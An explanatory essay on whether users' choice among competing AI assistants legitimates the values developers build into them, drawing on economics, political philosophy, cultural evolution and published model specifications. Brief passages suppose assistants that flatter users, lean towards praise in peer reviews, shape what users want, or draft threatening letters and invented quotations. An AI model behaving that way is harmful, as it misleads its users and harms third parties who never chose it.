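# Can user choice among competing AI assistants legitimate their values?

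## What is the argument that user choice can legitimate an assistant's values?

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, that people use directly to write, learn, plan and get advice. The developer, the company that trains an assistant and offers it to users, decides much of how it behaves, including which requests it refuses, how bluntly it corrects mistakes, and how it handles questions about abortion or immigration. A handful of companies make these decisions for hundreds of millions of people, which raises the question, familiar from politics, of who gave them the right to do so.

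One argument is that users legitimate an assistant's values by choosing to use it. Nobody has to use ChatGPT. A person who finds it preachy or spineless can try Claude or Gemini, and if enough people switch, the developers will notice. On this view, an assistant's values gain legitimacy much as manners, slang and moral ideas do, when many people adopt them over the alternatives. The view descends from consumer sovereignty, the economic doctrine that buyers' choices direct what firms produce and that buyers are the best judges of their own good.

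### What an assistant's values are, and how they get there

An assistant's values are its stable tendencies on matters people disagree about: what it refuses, how candid it is, whose interests it weighs, and what it says about contested questions. This definition applies whether or not the program has convictions.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with pairs of answers to the same request, one that it wants from its models and one that it counts as a violation. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the answer that mentions the heavy regulation and competition and provides the plan, not the one that starts with ethical questions for the founder. Two more cases come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave. In one, a user on the free plan who is short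 of money asks about upgrading. The approved answer compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough, while the rejected answer pushes the paid one. In the other, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI prefers a hedged answer that doesn't spoil the belief, because a parent may be listening with a child, and rejects a flat "no".

Reasonable people could disagree in at least two of these cases. Someone who lost a parent to lung cancer may prefer the assistant that raises the ethics of tobacco, and many people think a machine should never fudge the answer to a factual question. An assistant built to their taste would be no less competent than ChatGPT but would have different values.

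Such tendencies enter at several points. The developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large body of writing, and the choice of that material already affects how the model behaves, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of what they rate highly. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, was a draft guide for the researchers and annotators who produce those ratings. AI systems now do some of this work. Anthropic uses the written constitution for its Claude models to generate artificial training data and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) describes one method, in which Claude simulates chats to which the constitution's guidelines apply.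 Finally, a developer can change an assistant without retraining it by editing the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. In January 2026, OpenAI used this method to make the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

Developers' published documents set out how they intend their assistants to behave, and the two best-known were written for different readers. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as chiefly for humans, including its own staff, users and policymakers. Anthropic wrote its 84-page constitution, published on 21 January 2026, primarily for Claude itself, as Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully match the Spec, partly because training lags behind revisions and partly because a model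 can learn the right answer for the wrong reason and then behave wrongly in a new situation. A user who has read the document therefore has a fair idea of what the developer intends, but is less certain what the product will do.

### What the developers write about choice and commerce

User freedom is the first general principle in OpenAI's Model Spec, but OpenAI mostly means freedom within its own product. It ranks instructions by authority. At the top are "root" rules that nobody can override in conversation, mostly prohibitions on catastrophic or illegal uses. Below them come OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines that give way to context. For instance, asking the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. OpenAI prefers to put as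 many instructions as it can in this bottom layer, to avoid paternalism. In its 2026 account, it adds a reason that bears directly on legitimacy. If it had trained models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also denies there that more intelligent models would remove the need for such documents, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make between values.

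OpenAI applies a version of the argument from user choice to its business customers. It gives businesses that build on its models wide latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI doesn't use this argument to defend its own root rules. Instead, it says that it keeps them few and adopts one only where it believes the whole range of people using the technology needs it.

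In September 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section to the Spec called "No other objectives", which bars models from pursuing revenue or sales for OpenAI. The free-plan example above comes from that section. OpenAI later described the commitment as one to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That wording leaves OpenAI to judge which time spent with ChatGPT benefits users. The company has revised the Spec twice since October 2025, mainly to add and refine principles for teenage users, and its summaries of those revisions mention no change to the passages on user freedom or revenue.

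*Claude's Constitution* describes Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, and commercial success as central to the company's mission, because revenue pays for research on the most advanced models and gives Anthropic more influence over how the field develops. By this reasoning, Anthropic loses influence as well as money when customers leave, which gives customers leverage over the company. They might use that leverage to get better values, or only to get better and cheaper answers.

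### The worry that the argument answers

Human values have mostly changed without anyone in charge. Duelling stopped being honourable, and dancing on a Sunday stopped being scandalous, because many parents, preachers, novelists and neighbours pushed in various directions and other people went along or did not. An assistant's values, by contrast, are written by employees of the company that makes it. OpenAI reports that anyone on its staff may propose changes to the Model Spec, that dozens of people have written parts of it, and that a group drawn from several departments approves each update. The company also collects suggestions from the public and decides which to adopt. Anthropic, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, writes that the people creating powerful AI "have a chance to help them embody the best in humanity". This ambition is generous,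 but it assumes that a small number of people will decide what the best in humanity is.

The contrast is not sharp. Churches, states, school boards and advertisers have also tried to shape what people value, sometimes with great success, and assistants inherit much from the human writing in their training data. Assistants are unusual in that one edit can change how an assistant talks to millions of people at once, in private, with no intermediary who might object.

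Someone may have this worry and still think that the companies have chosen well. A decision is legitimate if it was rightfully made, and a decision can be good or popular without being legitimate. Suppose a retired judge who does not belong to a tennis club drafts new rules for it. Even if they improve on the old rules and most members who read them like them, they bind nobody until the club adopts them by its own procedure. A clumsy rule from the club's elected committee, however, binds every member, including those who dislike it. Similarly, a test showing that Claude gives sound advice, or a survey showing that people like its manners, would not settle whether Anthropic had the right to decide Claude's values. User choice could settle this only if picking an assistant authorizes its values the way the club's vote authorizes a rule.

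### The argument in steps

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Several developers offer assistants, and the assistants differ in their values.
2. People can choose among them and leave the one they have, freely and with a fair idea of what they are getting.
3. A user who freely picks an assistant thereby accepts its values for their own use (the consent claim).
4. Users' choices decide over time which values spread, because assistants that people abandon lose ground and developers copy the ones that people flock to (the selection claim).
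5. Developers know this, so the mere threat of users leaving makes them track what users care about (the discipline claim).
6. Values that spread through many free and uncoordinated choices have the same standing as the customs and ideas that have always spread in that way.
7. So the values of widely used assistants are legitimate, even though a few companies wrote them.

The consent claim requires that users know roughly what the assistant's values are, have an acceptable alternative, and make the choice themselves. The last condition fails for an employee whose firm has bought one assistant for everybody. The knowledge condition is even harder to meet, since a user typically sees an assistant's values one answer at a time. The assistant a user consented to can also change. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, conversations begun with them continued automatically on newer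 models. Even when every condition holds, users consent only for their own dealings with the assistant, not for the colleague who receives a harsh email it drafted or for the public debate that millions of its answers help to shape.

The selection claim does extend that far, and it can be true even if no user ever consented. It requires that assistants differ in their values, that users' choices respond to those differences rather than only to price or speed, and that developers carry the winning values over into their next models. This is a claim about what causes values to spread. Rumours and fashions in quack medicine also spread by selection, and their success does not give them any authority. The argument therefore depends heavily on its sixth step, which treats how values spread as a reason to regard them as legitimate. A defender can reply that nobody asks for a stronger justification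 for ordinary customs. An opponent will answer that customs seldom have an owner who profits from them and can quickly rewrite them.

The discipline claim holds only if users can leave, developers can tell why they left, and losing them costs more than changing the assistant. Few people need to leave, since a developer that responds early may see almost no departures. But responding to users is different from having their permission. An unelected governor who follows opinion polls closely may govern in ways people like, but is still unelected. The claim therefore supports legitimacy most strongly for those who think a decision's legitimacy depends largely on being answerable to the people it affects.

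The claims can also conflict. If the threat of losing users strongly influences every developer, and most users want similar things, the assistants will become alike. Selection then has little variety to act on, and consent becomes a choice among near-copies. Letting users adjust an assistant's behavior, as OpenAI does with its overridable defaults, would ease this problem, but only on matters where the developer allows it.

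### Who defends it

No published work appears to state the whole argument, but different authors defend parts of it, usually for other purposes. The selection claim seems to have the fewest defenders in writing about AI assistants, and its support comes mostly from theories of how cultures change.

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020), written when the leading assistants were Siri and Alexa, makes an argument very close to the consent claim. It argues that an assistant should put its user's interests first and be open about conflicts of interest. A truly loyal assistant would reflect the user's own values and social etiquette, including regard for other people. In simple assistants, designers would have to build in that regard, "implicitly consented to by the user when adopting the system". The paper also expects loyalty to sell, which is a version of the discipline claim.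 But it puts little weight on consent as it stands, observing that most users ignore the terms of use entirely and that companies often actively hide how they earn money from a free service. It argues that merely declaring a conflict of interest would not help much either, because firms would bury the declaration in unread documents or repeat it until people stopped noticing. The paper favours a clear legal framework for loyal assistants and discusses remedies ranging from pure market forces to strong regulation.

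The discipline claim has its most developed defence in two papers by computer scientists. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a worry among critics of the industry that companies build assistants that reflect their own incentives, and that none of them need share the user's aims. It proves that competition can still leave a user about as well off as a perfectly faithful assistant would, provided that the companies' biases differ in ways that can offset one another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to users who disagree among themselves, and finds that the answer depends a good deal on whether companies can tailor an assistant to each person. Both papers measure success by how well users fare by their own standards, which leaves open who had the right to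 decide. The second paper also assumes that users try the assistants on offer, learn how helpful each one is for the questions they care about, and choose the best without error.

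## Does buying something endorse the values built into it?

Economists and philosophers argued over a broader version of the consent claim long before companies sold AI assistants. They disagreed about whether a purchase expresses approval, what the buyer approves of, and whether many purchases give a seller the standing to continue.

### Spending as voting

The economist William Hutt brought the term "consumer sovereignty" into economics in the 1930s, most fully in *Economists and the Public* (1936). He defined consumers as sovereign as long as they have not handed over to political institutions the power they can exercise by demanding goods or refusing them. By this definition, a public keeps control of what its society produces when it buys freely instead of letting ministries decide.

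Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, described the market as a permanent election. In *Human Action* (1949), he compares the entrepreneur to a helmsman and the consumer to the captain. An owner who ignores consumers loses money and finally the business. Mises treats every penny as a ballot, and a better one than citizens get, because in an election only the votes for the winning side shape policy, while "on the market no vote is cast in vain". Publishers, for example, print detective stories for the majority and lyrical poetry for the few. He calls owners trustees of the consumers, "revocably appointed by an election daily repeated". He comes closest to treating purchases as consent in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, where he writes that the market leaves production to those "of whose conduct of affairs the masses approve by buying their products".

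A purchase doesn't show that the buyer endorses the values behind the product. Someone who buys a loaf of bread prefers it, at that price, to the others on the shelf. They may know nothing about how the baker runs his business, or they may know and disapprove. Mises did not think consumers' approval tracked merit either. He grants that boxing champions earn more than philosophers and that people are right to regret this.

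Some defenders of free markets rejected the metaphor of consumer sovereignty. Murray Rothbard, a student of Mises, argues against Hutt in *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty* that each person on a free market is sovereign only over their own person and property. Buyers do not rule producers, since either side may refuse to deal. On this view, Anthropic may give Claude whatever values it likes because Claude is its property, however many customers it has. Anyone who accepts this has no need to appeal to user choice, but it won't persuade people who doubt that ownership settles the matter.

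### What markets do better than elections

James Buchanan, an American economist who later won the Nobel prize for his work on political decisions, compared voting and buying more exactly in *Individual Choice in Voting and the Market* (1954). He looked at the position of the person choosing, not at which method produces better results for society. Most of the differences follow from the fact that a voter chooses for everybody, while a buyer chooses for themselves.

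A buyer gets the thing they pick, while a voter cannot know which option will win, even if they could foresee the effects of every option perfectly, and so may not back their favorite. The buyer bears the cost and so has a reason to weigh it, whereas the voter can abstain or support a project without counting what it costs. Buyers can take a little more of one thing and a little less of another, but the options on a ballot usually exclude each other. Finally, no buyer is outvoted and made to live with the majority's choice. The Italian legal scholar Bruno Leoni puts this last point more harshly in *Voting Versus the Market* (1991), saying that losing voters get something they do not want and must pay for it as if they had wanted it.

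Suppose a country voted on whether assistants should raise the ethics of smoking with anyone who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. If 51 percent said yes, every founder would have to hear about it. In a market, founders could choose an assistant that raises the issue or one that doesn't. Where a value affects only the person using the assistant, an election seems unlikely to add anything.

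In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) apply this reasoning to AI assistants, asking whether a developer coerces users by giving an assistant values they do not share. Their example is an assistant that refuses to order meat. If that assistant were the standard way to shop, so that buying meat without it took great effort, its developer could be coercing users. If users can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, the developer is not coercing them, just as a vegan supermarket does not coerce the people who walk past it.

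That is a good answer to a user who complains that Anthropic or Google has forced its morals on them, but it doesn't establish endorsement. A person who eats at the vegan café because it is next to the office has not been coerced, but has not endorsed veganism either. They have accepted the menu as a condition of getting lunch there. The consent claim is most plausible when it means this kind of acceptance, which removes the user's grounds for complaint without showing that they agree with the assistant's values.

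*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, tries to extend the same idea. Because people differ too much for any one community to be best for everyone, Nozick proposes a framework in which people may found any kind of community they like, others may join, and all may leave. Communities where nobody wants to live disappear. Those that last may impose rules that a state could not justify imposing on its citizens, such as a shared religion or a ban on private property, because members can leave. Members give a community its legitimacy by staying, and they need not approve each rule.

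An assistant with firm views would be legitimate by Nozick's standard if its users were able to leave but stayed. Nozick acknowledges that the real world falls short of his model in several ways: moving is costly, people do not know what other communities are like, some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, and communities affect their neighbours. He also gives a central authority the job of protecting the right to leave. In his original thought experiment, a dissatisfied member can create a new world by imagining it. A dissatisfied ChatGPT user can write instructions for it or switch to another company's product, but cannot train a rival from scratch.

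### Whose tastes the market serves

If spending is voting, as Mises argues, richer people get more votes. He replies that wealth in a pure market economy also comes from consumers' votes, since people become and stay rich only by serving consumers well. At best, this justifies fortunes made by selling things to willing buyers. It does little to justify inherited wealth or land grants. Buchanan is more careful. He holds that a poor buyer is as free from coercion as a rich one but has less power, and he concedes that the distribution of power before anyone chooses can make the market unacceptable. Voters may then redistribute income first and leave the choosing to the market. The weighting of votes is odder for AI assistants than for bread, because many people use assistants without paying, and businesses may cast the votes that count.

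People with unusual tastes can also lose out, even if they have plenty of money. In *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), the economist Joel Waldfogel argues that markets serve them badly when a product is expensive to create and people want different things. A firm has to recover the cost of creating a product from the people who want it, so what any one person can buy depends on how many others share their taste. Much of his evidence comes from local media. Black and white Americans tend to prefer different radio formats, and cities with larger Black populations have more stations aimed at Black listeners, who then listen more. A Black listener in a mostly white city has fewer of these stations to choose from than one with the same taste and money in a city with a larger Black population.

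Mises's example of lyrical poetry doesn't contradict this, because a book of poems is cheap to print. Buchanan says that no one overrules a buyer's vote when they make it, but that where production comes in large indivisible units, the vote can be lost later if too few buyers share the taste to keep the product going. He adds that such buyers did at least get the product while it existed. People who preferred GPT-5.1 to its successors were in this position after OpenAI retired it.

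How far this objection applies depends on how an assistant gets its values. Training a leading model is very expensive, so developers will not build one for every moral outlook. But giving a model instructions costs little, so where a developer lets users adjust the tone or the defaults, a person with rare tastes is about as well off as one with common tastes. The market therefore underserves minorities mainly on the points that the developer has fixed for everyone.

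### The consumer and the citizen

Buchanan gives another difference between buying and voting that counts against the consent claim. Voters know they are choosing for the group, so they may go by their values where shoppers go by their tastes. He imagines a man who votes for Prohibition while still visiting his bootlegger and sees no inconsistency. Another man advertises on billboards because his competitors do, but votes to ban billboards.

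Mark Sagoff, a philosopher of environmental policy, built a theory on this split. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few had visited the valley or expected to hike there, and many would have gone to the resort to ski and enjoy the nightlife, yet nearly all thought the government should refuse permission. They wanted the resort as consumers but opposed it as citizens. Sagoff argues that these attitudes differ in kind. Wanting the resort is a preference, which others can only satisfy or frustrate, while the judgment that it should not be built is a claim, which others can dispute and which may be wrong. An economist who adds up how much people would pay to save the valley therefore treats a claim as a preference.

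The students gave up nothing by making their judgment, and Buchanan warned that what looks like public spirit in a voter may only be a failure to weigh what they would really have to give up. That is a reason to distrust some citizens' judgments, but it does not make a purchase a judgment. Someone may subscribe to the assistant that flatters them most and also believe, on reasonable grounds, that no company should make flattering machines. Their subscription is evidence only of their preference for using that assistant.

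People who dislike what an organisation does can leave or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman calls these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses this distinction to argue that market relations rely on exit. The seller doesn't owe customers a say in the product's design or an answer to their objections. The market also responds to what people want regardless of their reasons, so a whim counts as much as a considered conviction if the buyer will pay the same for each. This works well for selling shoes but badly for goods that people share, because people need to work out together what those goods should be, and they can't do that by leaving.

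Hirschman observed that exit can also weaken voice. The customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. If the users who care about an assistant's candour move to a rival, the developer they leave hears less about candour, and mostly from people who do not care about it.

One remedy would be for users to choose assistants with their values in mind, as people do when they buy fair-trade coffee or boycott a clothing brand. Waheed Hussain's *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012) finds a problem with this kind of choice too. If enough consumers act together to bring about social change, they can compel a firm, its workers and its other customers to live by rules that no legislature passed. Being right about the cause is not enough to justify this, since a vigilante may also be right. Hussain argues that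 such campaigns are permissible when they work as a preliminary stage of democratic lawmaking. Among other things, they must serve a reasonable idea of the common good, involve open deliberation, and aim to put the question before the public's representatives.

These points create a problem for the larger argument from user choice. If users pick assistants for speed or price, their choices don't show which values they approve of. If they pick for values and mean to change what everybody gets, they exercise the sort of power that Hussain thinks needs a democratic warrant. The narrow consent claim avoids this problem, because a person who chooses a blunt assistant for their own use governs nobody else. The problem arises when someone presents the sum of such choices as the public's judgment.

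### Wants that producers create

All of this assumes that users arrive with wants of their own. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith denied that modern consumers do. In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), he argued roughly that production can't be defended by the wants it satisfies if it also creates them. He thought it created many of them, through advertising and through the example of neighbours who already own the goods. Galbraith imagines a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. It would be sensible for the man to find the shirts if the demons simply came to him, but if he had bred them himself, and every shirt stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

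Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-British economist, answered Galbraith in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepts that nearly all human wants apart from food, shelter and sex are acquired, and that we would not want most things if other people did not make them. But he argues that acquired wants can still be important. Nobody felt a need for novels before there were novels, and a taste for Jane Austen depends on Jane Austen having written. Teachers deliberately instil a taste for poetry in children, and no one concludes that the poetry is worthless. Hayek argues that Galbraith's reasoning would make all of culture worthless.

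Hayek's second point is that Galbraith blurs two claims when he writes that wants "depend on" production. Hayek accepts that everything on offer helps to shape what people want, but denies that any particular producer can decide what particular consumers will want. Each producer tries, but its rivals try to influence the same consumers, and the example of other consumers has more influence than any one producer. The consumer still chooses among all the offers. Hayek admits that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

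Hayek is right on the first point. A want is not discredited because it originated in someone else's work, and it is somewhat insulting to suggest otherwise. The economist Abba Lerner, writing in 1972, still resented a teacher who had answered his "I want that" with "You do not want that". Critics of assistants therefore cannot dismiss users' liking for a warm or deferential assistant merely because users acquired it from using one.

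The second point depends on facts that vary by product. Hayek relies on many producers working against each other, and on consumers who can see what their neighbours do. Car advertisements and neighbours' cars are public, but a conversation with an assistant is private and may go on for years, and the user may ask the assistant itself what to buy, what to believe or whether to switch. The conditions that Hayek thought would limit any one producer's influence could therefore be weaker here, though experiments would be needed to show whether assistants change what their users want.

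### People who never chose

An assistant's values also affect people who have never used it, and users cannot consent for them. Buchanan makes the general point that buyers do not consider the costs that spill over onto others.

One person's choice of AI assistant can affect people who had no say in it. In academic reviewing, for example, researchers score papers that others submit to a conference. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2024) estimated that reviewers used AI to help write at least 15.8 percent of the reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Those reviews tended to give higher scores than human reviews of the same papers, and receiving one raised a borderline paper's chance of acceptance by about 4.9 percentage points. Lenient reviewers may be more likely to use an assistant, so the software may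 not account for the whole gap. But if an assistant leans towards praise, a researcher who has never used one can lose a place to a rival whose reviewer did.

Harm to bystanders is not certain, however. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the renters, the assistants and six competing sellers. The contracts contained fees that a careful customer could avoid. Half of the 200 renters received an assistant, and a tenth never did. Economic theory suggests that sellers who lose fee income from assisted customers will raise the basic price for everyone, so that people without an assistant pay for those who have one. A simpler model, calibrated on the simulated agents' behavior, predicted that people without an assistant would pay an extra 3.60 dollars per renter-day. Across thirty simulated markets,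 the measured change was about 0.40 dollars, with a confidence interval from −0.60 to +1.30, which is not distinguishable from zero. Sellers did raise their basic rates, but they also cut or dropped fees, which helped everyone. These results come from a simulation and concern only prices, but they suggest that the effect on non-users depends on how other people respond, which neither the user nor the developer controls.

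The objection also varies with the value. Whether an assistant swears at its user matters to the user, but how readily it writes a threatening letter to a tenant, or whether it invents a quotation for an election leaflet, matters to the people who receive the letter or leaflet. The customer's satisfaction doesn't justify behaviour that affects others in this way, since the customer may be pleased with the very text that harms them.

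### Limits set in public

A defender of user choice can grant this and propose that the public, through law or some other open procedure, set limits that protect third parties, while people choose whatever assistant they like within those limits. Most markets already work this way. Diners choose restaurants and health inspectors close the dangerous ones, and no one thinks the inspections make diners' choices unreal. In Nozick's framework, too, an authority enforces everyone's rights while communities compete for members. Buchanan's theory has, in effect, the same structure, since he holds that people must vote on whether to leave something to the market or decide it by vote.

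Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a division of this kind, with a floor that no assistant may go below. An assistant should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but it must stay accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, assistants may differ on a wide range of disputed trade-offs. For example, an assistant may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not fabricate a testimonial for it. They admit that commerce limits how strict the floor can be, because users will drop an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch. The proposal is weak on legitimacy because they specify the floor themselves. They distrust a negotiated floor because a negotiation among people whose values violate the floor might endorse those values. OpenAI's root rules have the same form and the same weakness, since the company itself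 decides which rules everyone needs.

Steingrüber and Baum set out and then test the case for filling the gap with a democratic procedure. Reasonable people disagree about values and even about whether there are correct answers, so no developer can justify its choices by proving them right. Letting the affected people decide would provide a political justification in place of the missing theoretical one. People may also know better than experts what is good for them, and large groups can be accurate. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 percent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 percent. If each is right only 45 percent of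 the time, the majority in the larger group is almost certainly wrong.

The theorem assumes that the vote has a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated the vote, and it could also apply to a panel of experts. Steingrüber and Baum raise two deeper difficulties. First, any procedure has rules, such as equal votes or inclusive debate, that express values some people reject, so the procedure needs a justification from outside itself. Second, people who disagree deeply may agree only on a bare minimum, and a developer that adds whatever else the assistant needs is again imposing its own values. Leoni would add that organised minorities can capture a majority. In his example, ten voters in a hundred stand to share 100 dollars, funded by charging everyone one dollar. They can refund the charge to 41 others, win the vote, and still make money at the expense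 of the rest.

Steingrüber and Baum also point out that defenders of expert decision can appeal to the market. If several differently aligned assistants are always on offer, nobody is coerced, and the democratic argument from coercion loses its force. They favour a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, with safeguards against monopoly and against assistants that are all aligned alike. On their view, user choice is one of the safeguards, and some other procedure settles who sets the limits.

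In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a public procedure for choosing an assistant's values. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues report it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 American adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an assistant should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The software identified two groups that had differing opinions but agreed on many points. The researchers kept the statements that both groups supported, rewrote them as instructions, and trained a model on this public constitution. They then compared it with a model trained in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution.

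The two documents overlapped by about half. The public one put more weight on objectivity, impartiality, and accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and religion, and was more likely to answer a contentious request by reframing it positively than by refusing. On a test of political opinions, the two models showed similar leanings.

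The experiment answered a practical doubt by putting ordinary people's views into a model without measurably reducing its performance. It also supports the worry about bare minimums. The procedure kept only what both groups accepted, so it left out the matters on which the public disagreed, where a developer most needs authority. The participants voted on principles directly and could add their own, which gave them the kind of voice that Anderson finds missing from markets. But Anthropic set the terms, and the researchers chose the platform, moderated the statements and worded the final principles. All the participants were American, although not all of Claude's users are. Anthropic was also free to ignore the result. When it released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

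## Does the market select values the way a culture does?

The selection claim is that many people's choices together could decide which values spread, even if buying an assistant does not endorse its values. It likens the market for assistants to the way customs change. *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, gives an influential account of how that happens.

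### How customs spread

Boyd and Richerson treat culture as information that people get from one another, by teaching or imitation, and that affects what they do. People in any population hold different versions of it. For example, only some families say grace before dinner. People pass their versions on to children, friends and apprentices, seldom exactly as they received them. Some versions become more common because people are selective about what they copy.

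A farmer may try two kinds of seed and keep the one that yields more. Researchers now call this content bias, because the farmer judges the seed itself. An apprentice may copy the most admired cook, even the way she ties her apron, which is prestige bias. A newcomer may do what most people do. Boyd and Richerson count this as conformity only when the newcomer is disproportionately likely to follow the majority, for example more than 70 percent likely to take off their shoes indoors in a town where 70 percent of people do. People also revise a custom before passing it on, as when a mother drops a recipe step that never worked. Boyd and Richerson call this guided variation.

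### Assistants compared with customs

People choosing an assistant can copy in all of these ways. They can compare the answers of two products, ask what the best programmer in the office uses, or install what everyone else has. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who run AI assistants with little supervision, where those who do badly tend to imitate those who do better. Users can tell each other which model they use, what general attitude they gave it, and how satisfied they are. They cannot pass on the strategy the assistant follows, because even they usually don't know it. A way of behaving can therefore spread among people who have never observed it. This rarely happens with customs, since a newcomer has to see people take off their shoes before copying them.

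Models also inherit traits from their predecessors. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that developers ensure this by reusing designs, data and training environments. Companies also copy their rivals. When people abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for browsers such as Google's Chrome, Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which is built on the same technology as Chrome. Competitors could copy a popular assistant's manner in the same way.

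The market resembles a culture less closely in the number of variants it offers. Every speaker of a language talks a little differently, so others always have something new to pick up. Most general-purpose assistants, however, come from a handful of developers. Users add some variety through their own instructions, but these seldom reach anyone else.

Guided variation also works differently. When a million parents each adjust a custom, they do so in different directions and many of the changes cancel out, whereas retraining changes Gemini in the same way for all its users. Customs also usually outlive the people who hold them, but a model may last only a few months, as GPT-5.1 did, so someone who picks a model for its bluntness is in effect picking its developer.

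### Three assistants and their candour

An equation that George Price, an American scientist working in London, published in 1970 makes it possible to compare the effect of users' choices with the effect of retraining. It splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts. One part depends on whether the variants with more of the trait grow faster. The other depends on how the trait changes within each variant as it passes to the next generation. As Hendrycks notes, the equation contains no reference to genes, so it applies as well to products as to finches. In symbols:

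$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *z* is an assistant's score on the trait, and Δ*z* is the change in that score over a period. Its growth factor, *w*, is its number of users at the end of the period divided by its number at the start. A bar or E marks an average, and Cov, the covariance, is positive when higher-scoring assistants tend to grow faster. The averages and the covariance weight each assistant by its initial share of users.

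Take three imaginary assistants and suppose someone has scored their candour from 0 to 1.

| Assistant | Share of users | Candour | Growth factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.571 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.314 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.114 |

Average candour starts at 0.50 and average growth is 1.05. Multiplying share, candour and growth for each assistant and adding the results gives 0.534. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.525, gives a covariance between candour and growth of 0.009. Dividing that by 1.05 gives a rise in average candour of about 0.009. The rise is small because C, the most candid assistant, started with few users, and A still has 57 percent of all users.

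Suppose A's developer retrains it during the same period and its candour falls from 0.40 to 0.38. The retraining term is 0.6 × 1.0 × (−0.02) = −0.012, or −0.011 after dividing by 1.05. Average candour then falls by about 0.003, even though more candid assistants grew faster. A drop of 0.015 in A's score would have cancelled the effect of users' choices.

If the growth factors stayed the same for ten periods and nobody retrained anything, users' choices would raise average candour to about 0.60, but developers retrain far too often for that. A's slow growth could also help users if it led the developer to make A more candid, which would raise the average quickly. That would be an instance of the discipline claim, because selection by itself only moves users between existing products. If all three assistants were equally candid, switching could not change the average.

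### Do assistants differ enough?

Some evidence suggests that assistants' values are growing more alike. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". From these choices they calculated how highly each model valued each outcome. The higher the models scored on a standard knowledge test, the more closely their valuations agreed. The researchers suspect that the models learned similar values from overlapping training text. They also tested the models on 150 American policy proposals, and most of the models' preferences clustered towards the political left. A user who wanted an assistant with different politics would have had few options. However, these were models from early 2025, and they had to answer with a single letter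 and no context, unlike in a conversation.

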